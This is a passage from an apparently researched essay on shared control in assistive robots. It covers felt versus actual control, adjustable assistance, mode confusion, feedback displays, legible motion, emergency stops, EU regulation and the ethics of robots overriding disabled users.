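Ueda and colleagues' results suggest that a designer could automate 90% of a user's movement without telling her and still get high ratings, but she would have little control if she changed her mind about where to go. If she decided to follow the left end of the bar, 500 pixels from its centre, a joystick movement that would normally cover that distance would move the cursor only 50 pixels. The experiment could not show this loss of control because the researchers had asked everyone to follow the centre.

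A designer can make people feel more in control without giving them any control. In Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, people pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. On most trials the circle stopped by itself whatever they did, and the researchers had told them that such trials would occur. On half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed when they pressed the key. The flash didn't affect where the circle stopped, but people felt more responsible for stopping it when it flashed. In an earlier paper, Nakashima and Kumada (2020), *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, the same researchers describe their aim as maintaining the sense of agency "(illusorily)" while a machine is in control.

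This illusion would be harmful to someone who depends on a robot. Suppose the arm twitches slightly whenever the woman touches the joystick, then continues on its original path. She might let it bring hot soup towards her face because she believes she can steer it away. She would also have no reason to ask for better control, because she would think she already had it.

There are still good reasons to care about felt control. People who learn that nothing they do makes a difference can perform worse at later learning tasks, a phenomenon called learned helplessness. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* also describes studies in which people learned movements better when they could choose parts of their training, such as the order of the tasks. So a user who wrongly believes that she can't steer the arm may stop trying and get little use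 from the control she has. Collier and colleagues add that people may misuse or abandon a device if they don't feel in control of it, though their study did not follow anyone long enough to see this happen.

This makes felt control valuable but does not justify deceiving users. Designers can increase felt control by making the arm easier to predict and giving users real choices. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. Inoue and colleagues' result also suggests that designers may not need to hide the help to get the benefit.

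Researchers could check for deception by telling participants exactly what the robot had been doing and then asking them to rate their control again. They could measure actual control separately by asking participants to switch to another object halfway through a reach and timing how long they take to redirect the arm. A ten-second delay would be a problem even if participants rated their control highly.

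### Which settings should belong to the user

The user should at least control how much of the movement the robot may take over, and how soon. These settings affect how she uses her effort, and the right values depend on things she knows better than the designer does, such as whether she is tired or wants the practice. Limits on force, or on speed near the face, are different because a mistake could injure her, and she may need expert advice to set them.

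Jain and Argall proposed letting users set the confidence at which help reaches its maximum, the ceiling on alpha, or alpha itself. Setting alpha directly worked in Collier and colleagues' study, where the robot always knew the goal, but at home the robot will sometimes guess wrong. If the woman has set alpha to 0.75 and the robot wrongly guesses that she wants the cup, it keeps pulling her towards it until she turns the dial down. If 0.75 is only a ceiling, the robot can reduce its share when her pushes no longer fit its guess. A ceiling is therefore the better everyday setting, provided that it can go down to zero. The user should also be able to set how early help begins, because an arm with a lower ceiling can still start pulling before she has decided where to go.

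Software can still suggest more help, for example after she has overshot the cup five times, as long as it waits for her answer before raising the ceiling. Reducing help without asking also needs care, because if the robot does this while she is holding a full cup, she may suddenly have to do the part she finds hardest. It is usually better to make such changes between tasks.

Being able to adjust the amount of help is of little use if it takes ten minutes or a spare hand. Jain and Argall consulted an occupational therapist and a quadriplegic user, and designed a knob, a slider and two sets of buttons for people with different abilities. The knob requires some thumb and finger movement, while the slider and buttons do not. They had not yet tested these designs. One design used a single button, pressed once for more help and twice quickly for less. Someone whose hand shakes might press twice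 by accident and get less help when she wanted more, so the two-button version is probably safer for her.

The robot could also remember her last setting for each task, so that she does not have to turn the help down every morning to butter her toast and up again to pour her tea. Five or six levels of help would be enough, because most people in Collier and colleagues' study did not notice a difference of 0.1. She should try several before choosing, as Gopinath and colleagues' participants did, and again every few months in case her hands have changed.

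The arm will still need a starting level of help, and someone other than the user will probably choose it. To find out whether that level suits the user, a therapist could get her agreement to start it higher one week and lower the next, then see whether she moves it back.

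## Showing the person what the robot is doing and who is in control

Turning the robot's help up or down is only useful if the user can tell how much help she is getting. Suppose the arm keeps drifting away from the letter. The woman might turn the help down, push harder, or decide that the joystick is faulty, depending on what she thinks is causing the drift. The software's beliefs and the current value of alpha would make the cause easier to work out, but she usually can't see either.

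### What a user needs to be able to tell

To stay in charge of the arm, she needs to be able to find out:

- which mode it is in, because the same push can carry the cup forward in one mode and tip it over in another
- which goal the software has inferred
- how sure the software is of that goal
- how much of the movement is hers, which is 1 − α
- when any of these changes
- how to take control back

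If she knows one of these, she can't always infer the others. The robot's share of control roughly follows the software's confidence, but if she has set the ceiling on alpha at 0.3, she still does most of the steering even when the software has complete confidence that she wants the cup. She can also misread the arm's direction, because an arm that swings left may be heading for the tissues or going around a vase on its way to the cup.

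She can't keep track of all this while carrying hot tea, so the designer has to decide what to show all the time, what to announce only when it changes, and what to leave until she asks.

### Mode confusion

A mode error happens when someone does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another. The woman would make one if she pushed the joystick forward to move her tea, not realising that the arm was still in the mode that turns the wrist. Psychologists first studied mode errors in fairly simple devices such as word processors.

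Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this idea was too narrow for automated cockpits. A word processor changes mode only when its user does something. A flight management system, which can fly an airliner from take-off to landing, also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude. Pilots therefore have to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next, an ability Sarter and Woods call mode awareness. A pilot who loses mode awareness may take the wrong action, or fail to act because everything seems normal.

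One of their examples is the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. In their reconstruction, the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Because it was so close, the new selection put the aircraft into open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the automation maintains speed by lowering the nose. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

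Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, 65% of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not switch it off. A few could describe the settings correctly afterwards, which suggests they knew how the system worked but did not use that knowledge in time. Only four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he was just following the standard procedure.

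The pilots also had trouble taking control back. In another part of the test, they had to leave an automatic approach quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of several ways to do this, and 14 thought they could use at least one method that was inappropriate.

A robot arm can cause similar confusion even if it has no mode button. In the earlier example, the woman's share of the command fell from all of it to a quarter after two pushes of the joystick. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants did not notice when the robot took over completely, much like the pilots with the automatic throttle. The effect of a push can also change when the gripper closes on an object, because some software then switches from inferring what the user wants to pick up to inferring where she wants to put it. A push to the left that was evidence that she wanted the tissues is now evidence that she wants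 to put the object on the left side of the table.

A robotic arm has far fewer modes than an airliner, and its user can watch it move. But pilots have long training and a colleague who may notice what they miss, while a woman who uses the arm to eat alone may have had one afternoon of instruction. Mode confusion is probably less dangerous for her than for pilots, but there is no good reason to expect it to be rare.

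Sarter and Woods suggest fewer and simpler modes as one remedy. Wang and colleagues' rearranged joystick moves toward this by requiring fewer mode switches. For the modes that remain, Sarter and Woods propose displays that show what the automation has done and is about to do. They also suggest signaling mode changes through sound or touch, since the operator's eyes are often busy.

They are more doubtful about machines that block inappropriate commands. Such a machine would have to infer the person's intentions correctly, which robot arms often fail to do. They also discuss requiring every person and machine involved to agree to each command before it takes effect, but point out that this adds to the work automation is supposed to reduce. Meals would be very slow, for example, if a robot arm asked for permission every time its best guess about the person's intentions changed.

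Announcing every change in alpha would not work either, because alpha can change continuously and people tend not to notice small differences. The moment alpha passes 0.5 matters more, because beyond that point the user can no longer reverse the arm by steering in the opposite direction at the speed the robot is commanding. A short tone at that moment would give her a last chance to object while her joystick can still reverse the arm.

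### A box on a screen or a word in the ear

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) used the camera-based system from their 2025 study to test several ways of showing people which goal the software had inferred. Twenty-five people from a university campus, with an average age of 28, steered a seven-joint arm with a game controller. Only the feedback differed between the conditions that included help, while the rules for inferring the goal and combining the commands stayed the same.

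There were two tasks. In the shelving task, participants put drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. The sorting task was more cluttered, with six objects on the table, and participants had to put three of them in the right recycling bins in a set order. After each task, they chose the version they liked best:

| Version | What participants saw or heard | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
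|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse visual | A box around the most likely object, on a tablet | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | A box around every candidate, with its name, a confidence score and a colour from red to green | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | The name of the most likely object, whenever it changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | The name and confidence score of every object above 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
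| Teleoperation | Nothing | 4% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback worked about equally well. With any of them, the software's guess matched the person's goal for a significantly larger share of the time than without feedback. The guess also changed significantly less often during a trial, which Belsare and colleagues interpret as people making fewer corrections. Fewer changes could also mean that the software stuck to a wrong guess, but here its guesses were also right more of the time.

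The software was identical throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. If they saw the box jump to the wrong bottle, they could push more clearly towards the right one, and if it was already on the right bottle, they could leave the joystick alone. A woman with a tremor and only two signals is less able to make her intention clear in this way, so she might benefit less from the same box.

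Feedback had a less consistent effect on trust. In the sorting task, sparse visual feedback raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale, the only significant increase in either task. But it raised the average almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, so there is little reason to think that a box around the target builds trust only when the table is crowded.

Users are safer distrusting a robot arm that often guesses wrong, so more trust is not always better. In this study, some of the extra trust was probably deserved, because feedback made the arm's guesses more accurate.

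Participants disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One liked seeing the confidence scores in the shelving task but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Belsare and colleagues conclude that designers should match the amount of detail to the complexity of the task. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from two tasks that differed in more than clutter. A quarter of participants preferred the single box even for shelving, so it may be simpler to let each user choose.

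Participants rated visual feedback higher than speech for both understanding and trust. Detailed speech was especially unpopular, and one participant found it so distracting that they could not concentrate on the task. The robot's guess may also change before a spoken sentence ends. But a few people preferred to hear just the name of the object, because they did not have to look away from the arm.

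A confidence score can also mislead when the goal set is incomplete. If a tablet had shown "cup, 90%" while the woman was reaching for the letter, which was not in the set, she might have taken the score as a judgement about everything on the table, not just the cup and the tissues.

The rich display would also help her by showing no box around the letter. She would then know that pushing harder was pointless and that she should turn the help off. With a single box around the cup, she would see that the guess was wrong but not that she could never correct it by steering. The researchers did not test for this problem, since they had trained the object detector on the objects in the tasks. A good compromise might be to show one box while she steers and the full list when she asks for it.

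None of the four displays showed how much of the movement was the user's own. Collier and colleagues' dial did show alpha on a screen, but the user had chosen that value herself. When the software changes alpha, a bar that fills as the robot's share grows would probably be easier to read at a glance than a number.

### Movement that shows where the arm is going

Users who check a tablet to see what the robot is doing have to look away from the cup. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the arm's own movement to show which goal the software has inferred. Legible motion is movement chosen so that an observer can tell early which goal it is heading for. Dragan and colleagues had formalised the idea for robots pursuing their own goals, but in shared autonomy the movement has to show what the robot has inferred about the user's goal.

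Suppose someone has moved the tissues to just left of the cup. The shortest routes to the two objects start in almost the same direction, so the woman can't tell at first which one the arm is heading for. If the arm swings slightly to the right before turning towards the cup, she can rule out the tissues much sooner.

Liu and colleagues give each possible movement a score:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | closest rival)

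Here P is the probability that a person heading for that goal would make this movement, according to the same kind of user model that the software uses to infer goals. The closest rival is whichever other goal makes the movement most likely. A score of zero means the movement fits both goals equally well, and a higher score means it points more clearly to the inferred goal.

For example, suppose a step straight towards the cup has a probability of 0.5 if the woman wants the cup and 0.45 if she wants the tissues. Its legibility, using natural logarithms, is about 0.1. A step that bends to the right has a probability of 0.3 if she wants the cup and 0.15 if she wants the tissues. People take this step less often for either object, but it is twice as likely if she wants the cup, so its legibility is about 0.7.

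The arm also has to get to the cup, so the software picks the movement with the highest value of:

λ × legibility − remaining distance to the goal

The designer sets λ (lambda), the weight on legibility. Suppose the straight step would leave 29 centimetres to go and the bending step 29.1. If λ is 0, the arm takes the straight step. If λ is 1, the bending step scores higher, at −28.4 compared with −28.9 for the straight step, so the arm bends to the right.

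In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two goals that were close together on the far side of a screen. Halfway there, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people felt understood in 38% of trials and named the inferred goal correctly in 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With legible motion, both figures were 96% at a medium setting of λ and 99% at a high one.

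Making the robot more legible did not always make it better to work with. Participants rated the high-legibility setting the most intuitive, at 8.35 out of 10 compared with 6.7 for the medium setting, but rated collaboration at about 7 for both. Some found the robot too assertive at the high setting.

Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, average ratings of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. People pushed the joystick 27% less hard on average, but each reach took 12% (1.2 seconds) longer because the arm no longer took the shortest route. Multiplying the average push by the time suggests that the total effort per reach fell by about 18%, so someone whose hand tires easily would probably accept the delay.

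The researchers did not stop the real arm to ask participants which goal it had inferred, because they thought doing so would be disruptive and less safe. The test with the real arm therefore shows that people liked the movement and pushed less, but only the simulation directly shows that they understood it.

Liu and colleagues also did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They acknowledge that clear, forceful movement could make such a mistake more noticeable and harder to ignore. Noticing the mistake early is an advantage only if the user still has enough control to correct it, and their rule for sharing control may not leave her enough. Converted to the robot's share, it is:

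α = 0.4 + 0.4 × confidence factor × closeness factor

The confidence factor is 0 while belief in the goal is 0.6 or less and rises to 1 when the software is certain. The closeness factor rises from 0 to 1 as the arm approaches the goal. The paper describes the low-confidence case as "preserving full user control", but the robot still contributes 40% of the command.

Halfway across the simulated workspace, a fully confident robot would have had about 70% of the control. If a participant noticed that it was heading for the wrong goal and pulled straight back at full speed, it would still have moved towards that goal at about two-fifths of full speed. She might have changed the software's guess about her goal by continuing to pull, but if she had let go, the robot would have taken over completely.

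An incomplete goal set can also make legible motion misleading. The software compares the inferred goal only with the other goals on its list, so a movement that is clear by its measure may still mislead the person watching. To show that it is heading for the cup and not the tissues, the arm bends to the right, but the unlisted letter is also on the right. If the woman wants the letter, she may let go of the joystick because she thinks the arm has understood her, and the arm will then go to the cup.

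The experiments had only two possible goals, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method works with many objects or with objects one behind another. If the tissues were directly behind the cup, the user might not be able to tell which one the arm was heading for, even if it bent to one side. A box on a screen could still show which one it was.

### Augmented reality and touch

An augmented reality headset adds graphics to the wearer's view of the room, so it could put the box around the cup itself instead of around a picture of it. Belsare and colleagues mention several earlier experiments with such displays. Zolotas and Demiris used a headset to explain the help a robotic wheelchair was giving, and Brooks and Szafir showed a robot's planned destination and route.

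Touch feedback leaves the eyes and ears free. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved agreement between person and robot and made users more satisfied. Mullen and colleagues compared it with augmented reality. According to Belsare and colleagues, these studies tested each display as part of a particular system, so they do not show how much the display itself contributed.

Both methods have practical drawbacks for the woman at the table. If she can't lift her arms, she depends on a carer to put on and take off the headset, which is meant to give her more control. A vibrating joystick is simpler, but some people with spinal cord injuries have little feeling in their hands. If she is one of them, the vibration would have to be somewhere she can feel it, such as her shoulder.

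### Users who can't see, hear or interpret the signal

Neither of the two 2026 experiments shows which signals work for disabled people, and neither compared channels for people with visual, hearing or cognitive impairments. Belsare and colleagues leave testing with users who have motor impairments to future work, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether any of their participants were disabled. The abilities each signal requires still give some idea of who would have trouble with it.

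A person who steers a robot with her head or eyes may have difficulty with a screen even if her eyesight is perfect. In Douglas and colleagues' simulated kitchen, participants could drive the robot by looking at parts of a screen. In a system like that, glancing at a display could count as a command, so the designer would have to put the display somewhere the eye tracker ignores, or use sound.

A blind user cannot see boxes on a screen or an arm bending to the right, so she would have to rely on speech and touch. The participants in Belsare and colleagues' study disliked detailed speech, but they could already see the arm and the objects, so she might want much more speech than they did. She may also need to be told things that a sighted user can see, such as how close the fork is to her mouth.

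A deaf person would miss a spoken warning but could use a screen, vibration or the arm's movement. Missing the warning matters most when something changes suddenly, because the person may be looking elsewhere. Someone with partial hearing might hear the robot well in a quiet room but not at all in a crowded dining room.

Percentages and colour codes seem a poor choice for people with cognitive impairments, who would have to remember what they mean. Legible motion needs no code, but a person might still see the bend in the robot's path as a fault or find it alarming. A picture of the cup, or the word "cup" spoken once, may be easier to follow. These are guesses, and people with dementia, brain injuries and learning disabilities probably have different needs.

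Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to announce important changes through at least two channels. For example, when the software switches its guess from the tissues to the cup, the box could move and a voice could say "cup". The user should be able to turn off either, because a voice that helps her when she eats alone may interrupt her when she has company.

A therapist could also check the signals with each user by asking Liu and colleagues' question, what the arm is going to do next, while it moves slowly with an empty cup. If the user often can't say, the display isn't working for her, even if she likes it. The therapist should also ask her to show how she would take back control, because many of the pilots had wrong ideas about that. This doesn't test whether the stop itself works, which has to be checked separately.

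### What EU law will require

Manufacturers who sell machines in the EU will have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027. Under its Annex III, a machine designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why".

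This duty is weaker than it sounds because it is one of several ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when reducing an operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. The words "where relevant" also leave room to dispute when it applies. The annex does not specifically require a robot to show how confident it is or how much of the movement is the user's own, so a manufacturer might meet this requirement with a single box around the cup.

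Annex III also requires that where one control can perform several actions, the machine clearly display which action it will perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. This seems to cover a joystick that moves the gripper in one mode and turns it in another. The information needed to control the machine must be unambiguous and easy to understand, and must not overload the operator. Manufacturers must also adapt the controls and displays to the foreseeable characteristics of operators. For a robot sold to people with disabilities, these surely include impairments of sight, hearing or movement.

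The rules may become more detailed. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that since 27 July 2026, the technical requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery are to be set in the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the EU's AI Act. They must be added by 2 August 2028. Robots sold as medical devices also come under separate EU rules, so the requirements for a particular arm may depend on how its manufacturer classifies it.

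In a care home, the definition of an operator could determine who is told what a robot is about to do. It includes anyone who operates, adjusts or maintains the machine, so a woman who steers a robotic arm with her own joystick is an operator. If the staff set up a feeding robot and start it for her, she may count only as an "exposed person", someone in the area where the machine could injure her. The duty to explain planned actions would then be owed only to the staff, even though the fork is moving towards her mouth.

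## Stopping the robot, and when it may override its user

A user who sees the fork coming too soon still needs a way to stop it. Factory robots usually have a large red stop button that anyone nearby can hit with a palm. The woman at the table can't lift her arm, so only her carer could press a button on the robot's base, and she would have no way to use it when eating alone.

Robots can also override their users. A powered wheelchair with sensors can block its user from driving forward, and a feeding robot could withhold food that its software lists as dangerous. Whether a robot should have that power over an adult is harder to decide than where to put its stop button.

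### A stop the user can reach

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. This woman might be able to use a switch next to her head, a tube she sips or blows into, or a spoken word. But she can't speak clearly or use the tube with her mouth full, and turning her head to press a switch is a bad idea when there is a fork at her lips. Two stops that use different parts of the body are safer than one, because a mouthful of food or a muscle spasm is less likely to block both.

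Another option is to keep the teleoperation rule that letting go of the joystick stops the robot. This works even if she faints, but not if her hand spasms and clamps onto the joystick. Some hand-held controls for industrial robots deal with a similar problem by letting the robot move only while the operator holds a switch halfway in, so either letting go or gripping too hard stops it. But a person with weak hands probably couldn't hold a switch halfway for a whole meal.

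Frightened people don't always use the stop command they have learned. *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde et al., 2016) describes ten care-home residents riding in a wheelchair that drove itself. They could stop it by pulling the joystick back or telling the researcher. As it approached a table, some instead waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out and tapped the table. A researcher was there to notice, but an unsupervised chair would keep going unless it had been designed to recognise these reactions. A robot that treats them as stop commands will sometimes stop by mistake, for example when its user waves to a friend. This does little harm if the robot stops in a safe position and the user can easily restart it.

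### Where the robot should come to rest

A stopped robot does not always hold its position. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop keeps the power on so that the machine can hold its position. A category 0 stop may let an arm without brakes sag into the user's lap while holding a bowl of soup, or lock an arm with brakes while the fork is between the user's teeth.

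The right resting position depends on what the robot is doing:

| When the stop comes | Danger if the robot freezes | Safer stopping state |
|---|---|---|
| A fork is at the user's mouth | She may cough or jerk forward onto it | The fork backs away slowly and rests clear of her face |
| The arm is carrying hot tea | The cup stays above her lap, or tips if the arm loses power | The arm keeps the cup level and lowers it to the table |
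| A powered lift is holding her above the bed | She hangs there and can't get down | The lift holds her until someone has checked what is below, then lowers her, by hand if the power has failed |
| The gripper has closed on her sleeve | She can't pull free | The gripper opens and the arm goes slack enough to push away |
| A wheelchair is on a level floor | Very little | The chair brakes and stays put |
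| A wheelchair is halfway across a road | Traffic may hit her | The chair lets her steer slowly to the kerb |

The Machinery Regulation allows for this. An emergency stop has to end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and where necessary it must trigger protective movements or let someone trigger them. But the robot can choose the wrong protective movement. If the woman has bitten down on the fork, pulling it back could hurt her teeth, so the arm needs a low limit on how hard it can pull. She should also practise the stop with an empty fork, because an unexpected movement after she has told it to stop could frighten her.

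A person in a stopped machine may be safe but stranded. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications and found that robots meant for company and conversation may make people less dependent on other people but more dependent on technology, which becomes a serious problem when a robot malfunctions. With a lift or a wheelchair, the problem is physical. Many powered wheelchairs have levers that release the motors so that someone can push the chair, but the person sitting in it often can't reach them. Users need a way to call for help that still works after the robot has stopped.

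The user also needs a say in what happens after a stop. Under the regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. This prevents accidents, but a busy member of staff could still restart a feeding robot without asking why its user stopped it.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

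- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it has produced
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI, so it covers only some assistive robots. AI in a physical product counts as high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and if the relevant EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Some medical devices need this assessment, but powered wheelchairs usually belong to the lowest-risk class, which manufacturers mostly certify themselves. Some robot arms may belong to that class too. A wheelchair that can overrule its driver might therefore fall outside the Article. Under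 the change that EUROGIP describes, robots sold as machinery will get their AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead.

The 2026 amendments, which the National Law Review summarised in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and marking exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date normally applies to an assistive robot sold as a medical device. But the list of sensitive uses includes emotion recognition, so a robot like the one Liang and colleagues tested, which took over an arm when its user seemed frustrated or sad, might have to comply by the earlier date.

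Article 14 also does not specify who controls the stop button. It refers to the people assigned to oversee the system, and the Act makes the organisation using the system responsible for assigning them. A care home could assign its staff and put the button at the nurses' station. Someone who uses her own robot at home for private purposes has no duty to assign anyone, though the manufacturer must still make oversight possible. The Article does not clearly require that a person being fed by a robot be able to stop it herself.

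### Three ways a wheelchair can overrule its driver

Viswanathan and colleagues gave their ten residents three kinds of help with driving, which differed in how much the chair took over. A researcher standing nearby simulated part of the chair's autonomy by watching for obstacles and overriding the resident's joystick with a wireless game controller. The team explained this before each session, but several residents seemed to believe that the chair was acting by itself.

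In the first mode, the chair could only slow down and stop. Its speed started at 30 centimetres per second, and it always had to stay at least two seconds away from a collision. That amounts to a limit on its speed towards an obstacle:

maximum speed = distance to the obstacle ÷ 2 seconds

The driver could still go at full speed 60 centimetres from an obstacle, but at 40 centimetres the limit was 20 centimetres per second, and at 30 centimetres the chair stopped. She could then drive away from the obstacle but not towards it, unless it was something she was meant to park at, such as a table, in which case she could creep forward.

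In the second mode, the chair turned away from any obstacle within 30 centimetres without slowing down, so the driver lost some control over direction. In the third mode, the chair drove the whole route and ignored every command except one to stop.

The arbitration weight, alpha, rises for direction but not for speed in the second mode, and is 1 in the third. Alpha doesn't describe the first mode well, because a chair that stops adds no movement of its own. The chair blocks some of the driver's commands and leaves her to find another way.

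### What the residents preferred

The residents were between 62 and 98 years old, lived in three care homes in British Columbia, and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Each completed five everyday tasks, including getting in and out of a lift, backing into a space between two chairs, and driving along a corridor. They did every task three times in each mode, for a total of 45 trials per person, and ranked the modes after each task. This gave 50 rankings:

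| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction or stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering correction or self-driving | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Self-driving or stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

Both of steering correction's leads were statistically significant, but all 50 rankings came from the same ten people, so a few residents with firm views could account for much of the difference. The result is somewhat more convincing because steering correction ranked above stopping in each of the five tasks, although the margin was small when residents parked at a table.

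Even people who want to be in charge can be frustrated by the weakest intervention, a chair that just stops, because it leaves them facing an obstacle with no momentum and no hint about how to get around it. One resident complained that this mode was "not really doing much to help", and another that "it takes hours to get in here". Steering correction took over more of the movement but let residents reach their destinations.

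They also did not want the chair to do as much as possible. In the obstacle course, eight of the ten preferred having the chair correct their steering to having it drive itself. In the corridor, where most daily journeys begin, five preferred self-driving and two preferred steering correction. A man with Parkinson's disease said he would have no choice but to let the chair drive when his symptoms were bad, but wanted to drive at other times. One woman wanted the chair to go where she wanted "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it didn't hurt anyone.

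The study had no mode in which the chair simply obeyed the user. Five of the ten residents had already been refused a powered wheelchair, and the researchers thought an ordinary one would put them in danger. For these five, the realistic alternative to a chair that can overrule them is no powered chair. Viswanathan and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Zeng and others, whose five participants had cerebral palsy or brain injuries that had kept them from using powered wheelchairs. All five could drive one that gently pulled them towards a route they had selected.

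A power to override the user can give her more freedom, but only if she can't drive safely without it. The most experienced driver among the residents said that the system made no difference to his driving and that he wouldn't use it. If his care home had made the system a condition of having a powered chair, he would have gained nothing from it.

These preferences might change if the chair really drove itself. The human operator steered almost perfectly, but sensors can mistake a curtain for a wall. The researchers also chose every destination, so the study could not show how residents would react if the chair took them to the wrong room. One man wanted to be able to change his mind about the destination on the way.

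*A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that runs without a hidden operator and is built on a driver-assistance product for commercial wheelchairs. It intervenes as little as its safety limits allow, and always in the same way in the same situation, which should make it easier to predict. Users consistently liked it, and in many situations their steering input improved. The effects varied widely with the person's impairment, the control device, the task, and how long they had used the system. These were case studies of a system for people with motor impairments, so they don't show how someone with dementia would manage with it.

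### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with what a person decides or does, against her will, for her own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may grab him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold and the man knows the danger, the passer-by should leave the decision to him.

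Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows interference only when a person's choice is not voluntary enough, for instance because she doesn't know an important fact, or for as long as it takes to check whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows interference with a choice that is informed and voluntary.

Stopping a wheelchair at a step its driver hasn't seen is soft paternalism. If she knows about the step and wants to go down it anyway, stopping her is hard paternalism. The chair can't distinguish these cases from one push of the joystick, but it can stop, alert her to the step, and continue slowly if she pushes again. The mock wheelchair already did something similar when residents parked at a table. A step high enough to tip her over is a harder case, but even then she might know that a friend is standing behind her to hold the chair.

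Stopping the chair when it is about to hit another resident isn't paternalism, because it protects somebody else. The woman who would accept a wrong turn as long as it hurt nobody set roughly the same limit as Mill.

Disability advocates have a further objection to overprotection. Robert Perske made it in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the term of its time for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske argued that risk is part of ordinary life and that people grow by facing it. Removing every risk from a disabled person's life takes away some of her dignity, because it treats her as incapable. The argument applies to risks she has chosen, or would choose if allowed, but not to hazards such as a faulty lift that could drop her.

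In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), Noel and Amanda Sharkey warned that robots meant to keep older people safe could become authoritarian by small steps. A robot that turns off a forgotten cooker may prevent a fire. Much the same reasoning could justify a robot that blocks the way to the kitchen, and then one that keeps its owner indoors when the pavement is icy. Each step prevents some accidents, so a designer who considers only safety has no obvious place to stop. Soft paternalism sets a limit by letting the robot turn off a cooker its owner has forgotten, but not one she is using.

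In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) use "robot-mediated paternalism" for cases where a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't want the action or doesn't know its purpose. They say "mediated" because a robot has no benevolent intentions, so any judgement of its behaviour has to include the people who designed it. In their example, María lives alone after a stroke, and her son Matthew gives her a robot that sends him alerts about her health. Although the robot never blocks her way or refuses a command, it acts paternalistically every time it alerts him without her consent. If he has imposed it on her, its presence is also paternalistic.

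They call paternalism ableist when its only justification is that the person is disabled. One test is whether people without disabilities would accept the same restriction. Many new cars brake automatically before a collision, so building the same feature into a wheelchair doesn't treat its driver as less capable than other drivers. A feeding robot that refuses to pick up cake fails the test, because non-disabled people aren't sold forks that limit what they can eat.

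A robot can restrict a person's choices without ever refusing an order. Using the capability approach, *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines unjustified paternalism as replacing a person's set of options, without adequate justification, with a set that somebody else considers best for her. This can happen when someone buys or designs an AI product to help a person without understanding what she values. If a feeding robot's menu lists only soft foods, for example, its user cannot order toast, so the robot never has to refuse it.

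### When carers put safety first

In 2014, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed an ethical framework for robots in the homes of older people who have the capacity to make their own decisions. According to *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, they named six values (autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness) and gave priority to autonomy. They later asked older people and carers in several countries about conflicts between these values, and the participants agreed that autonomy should come first except where safety was at risk.

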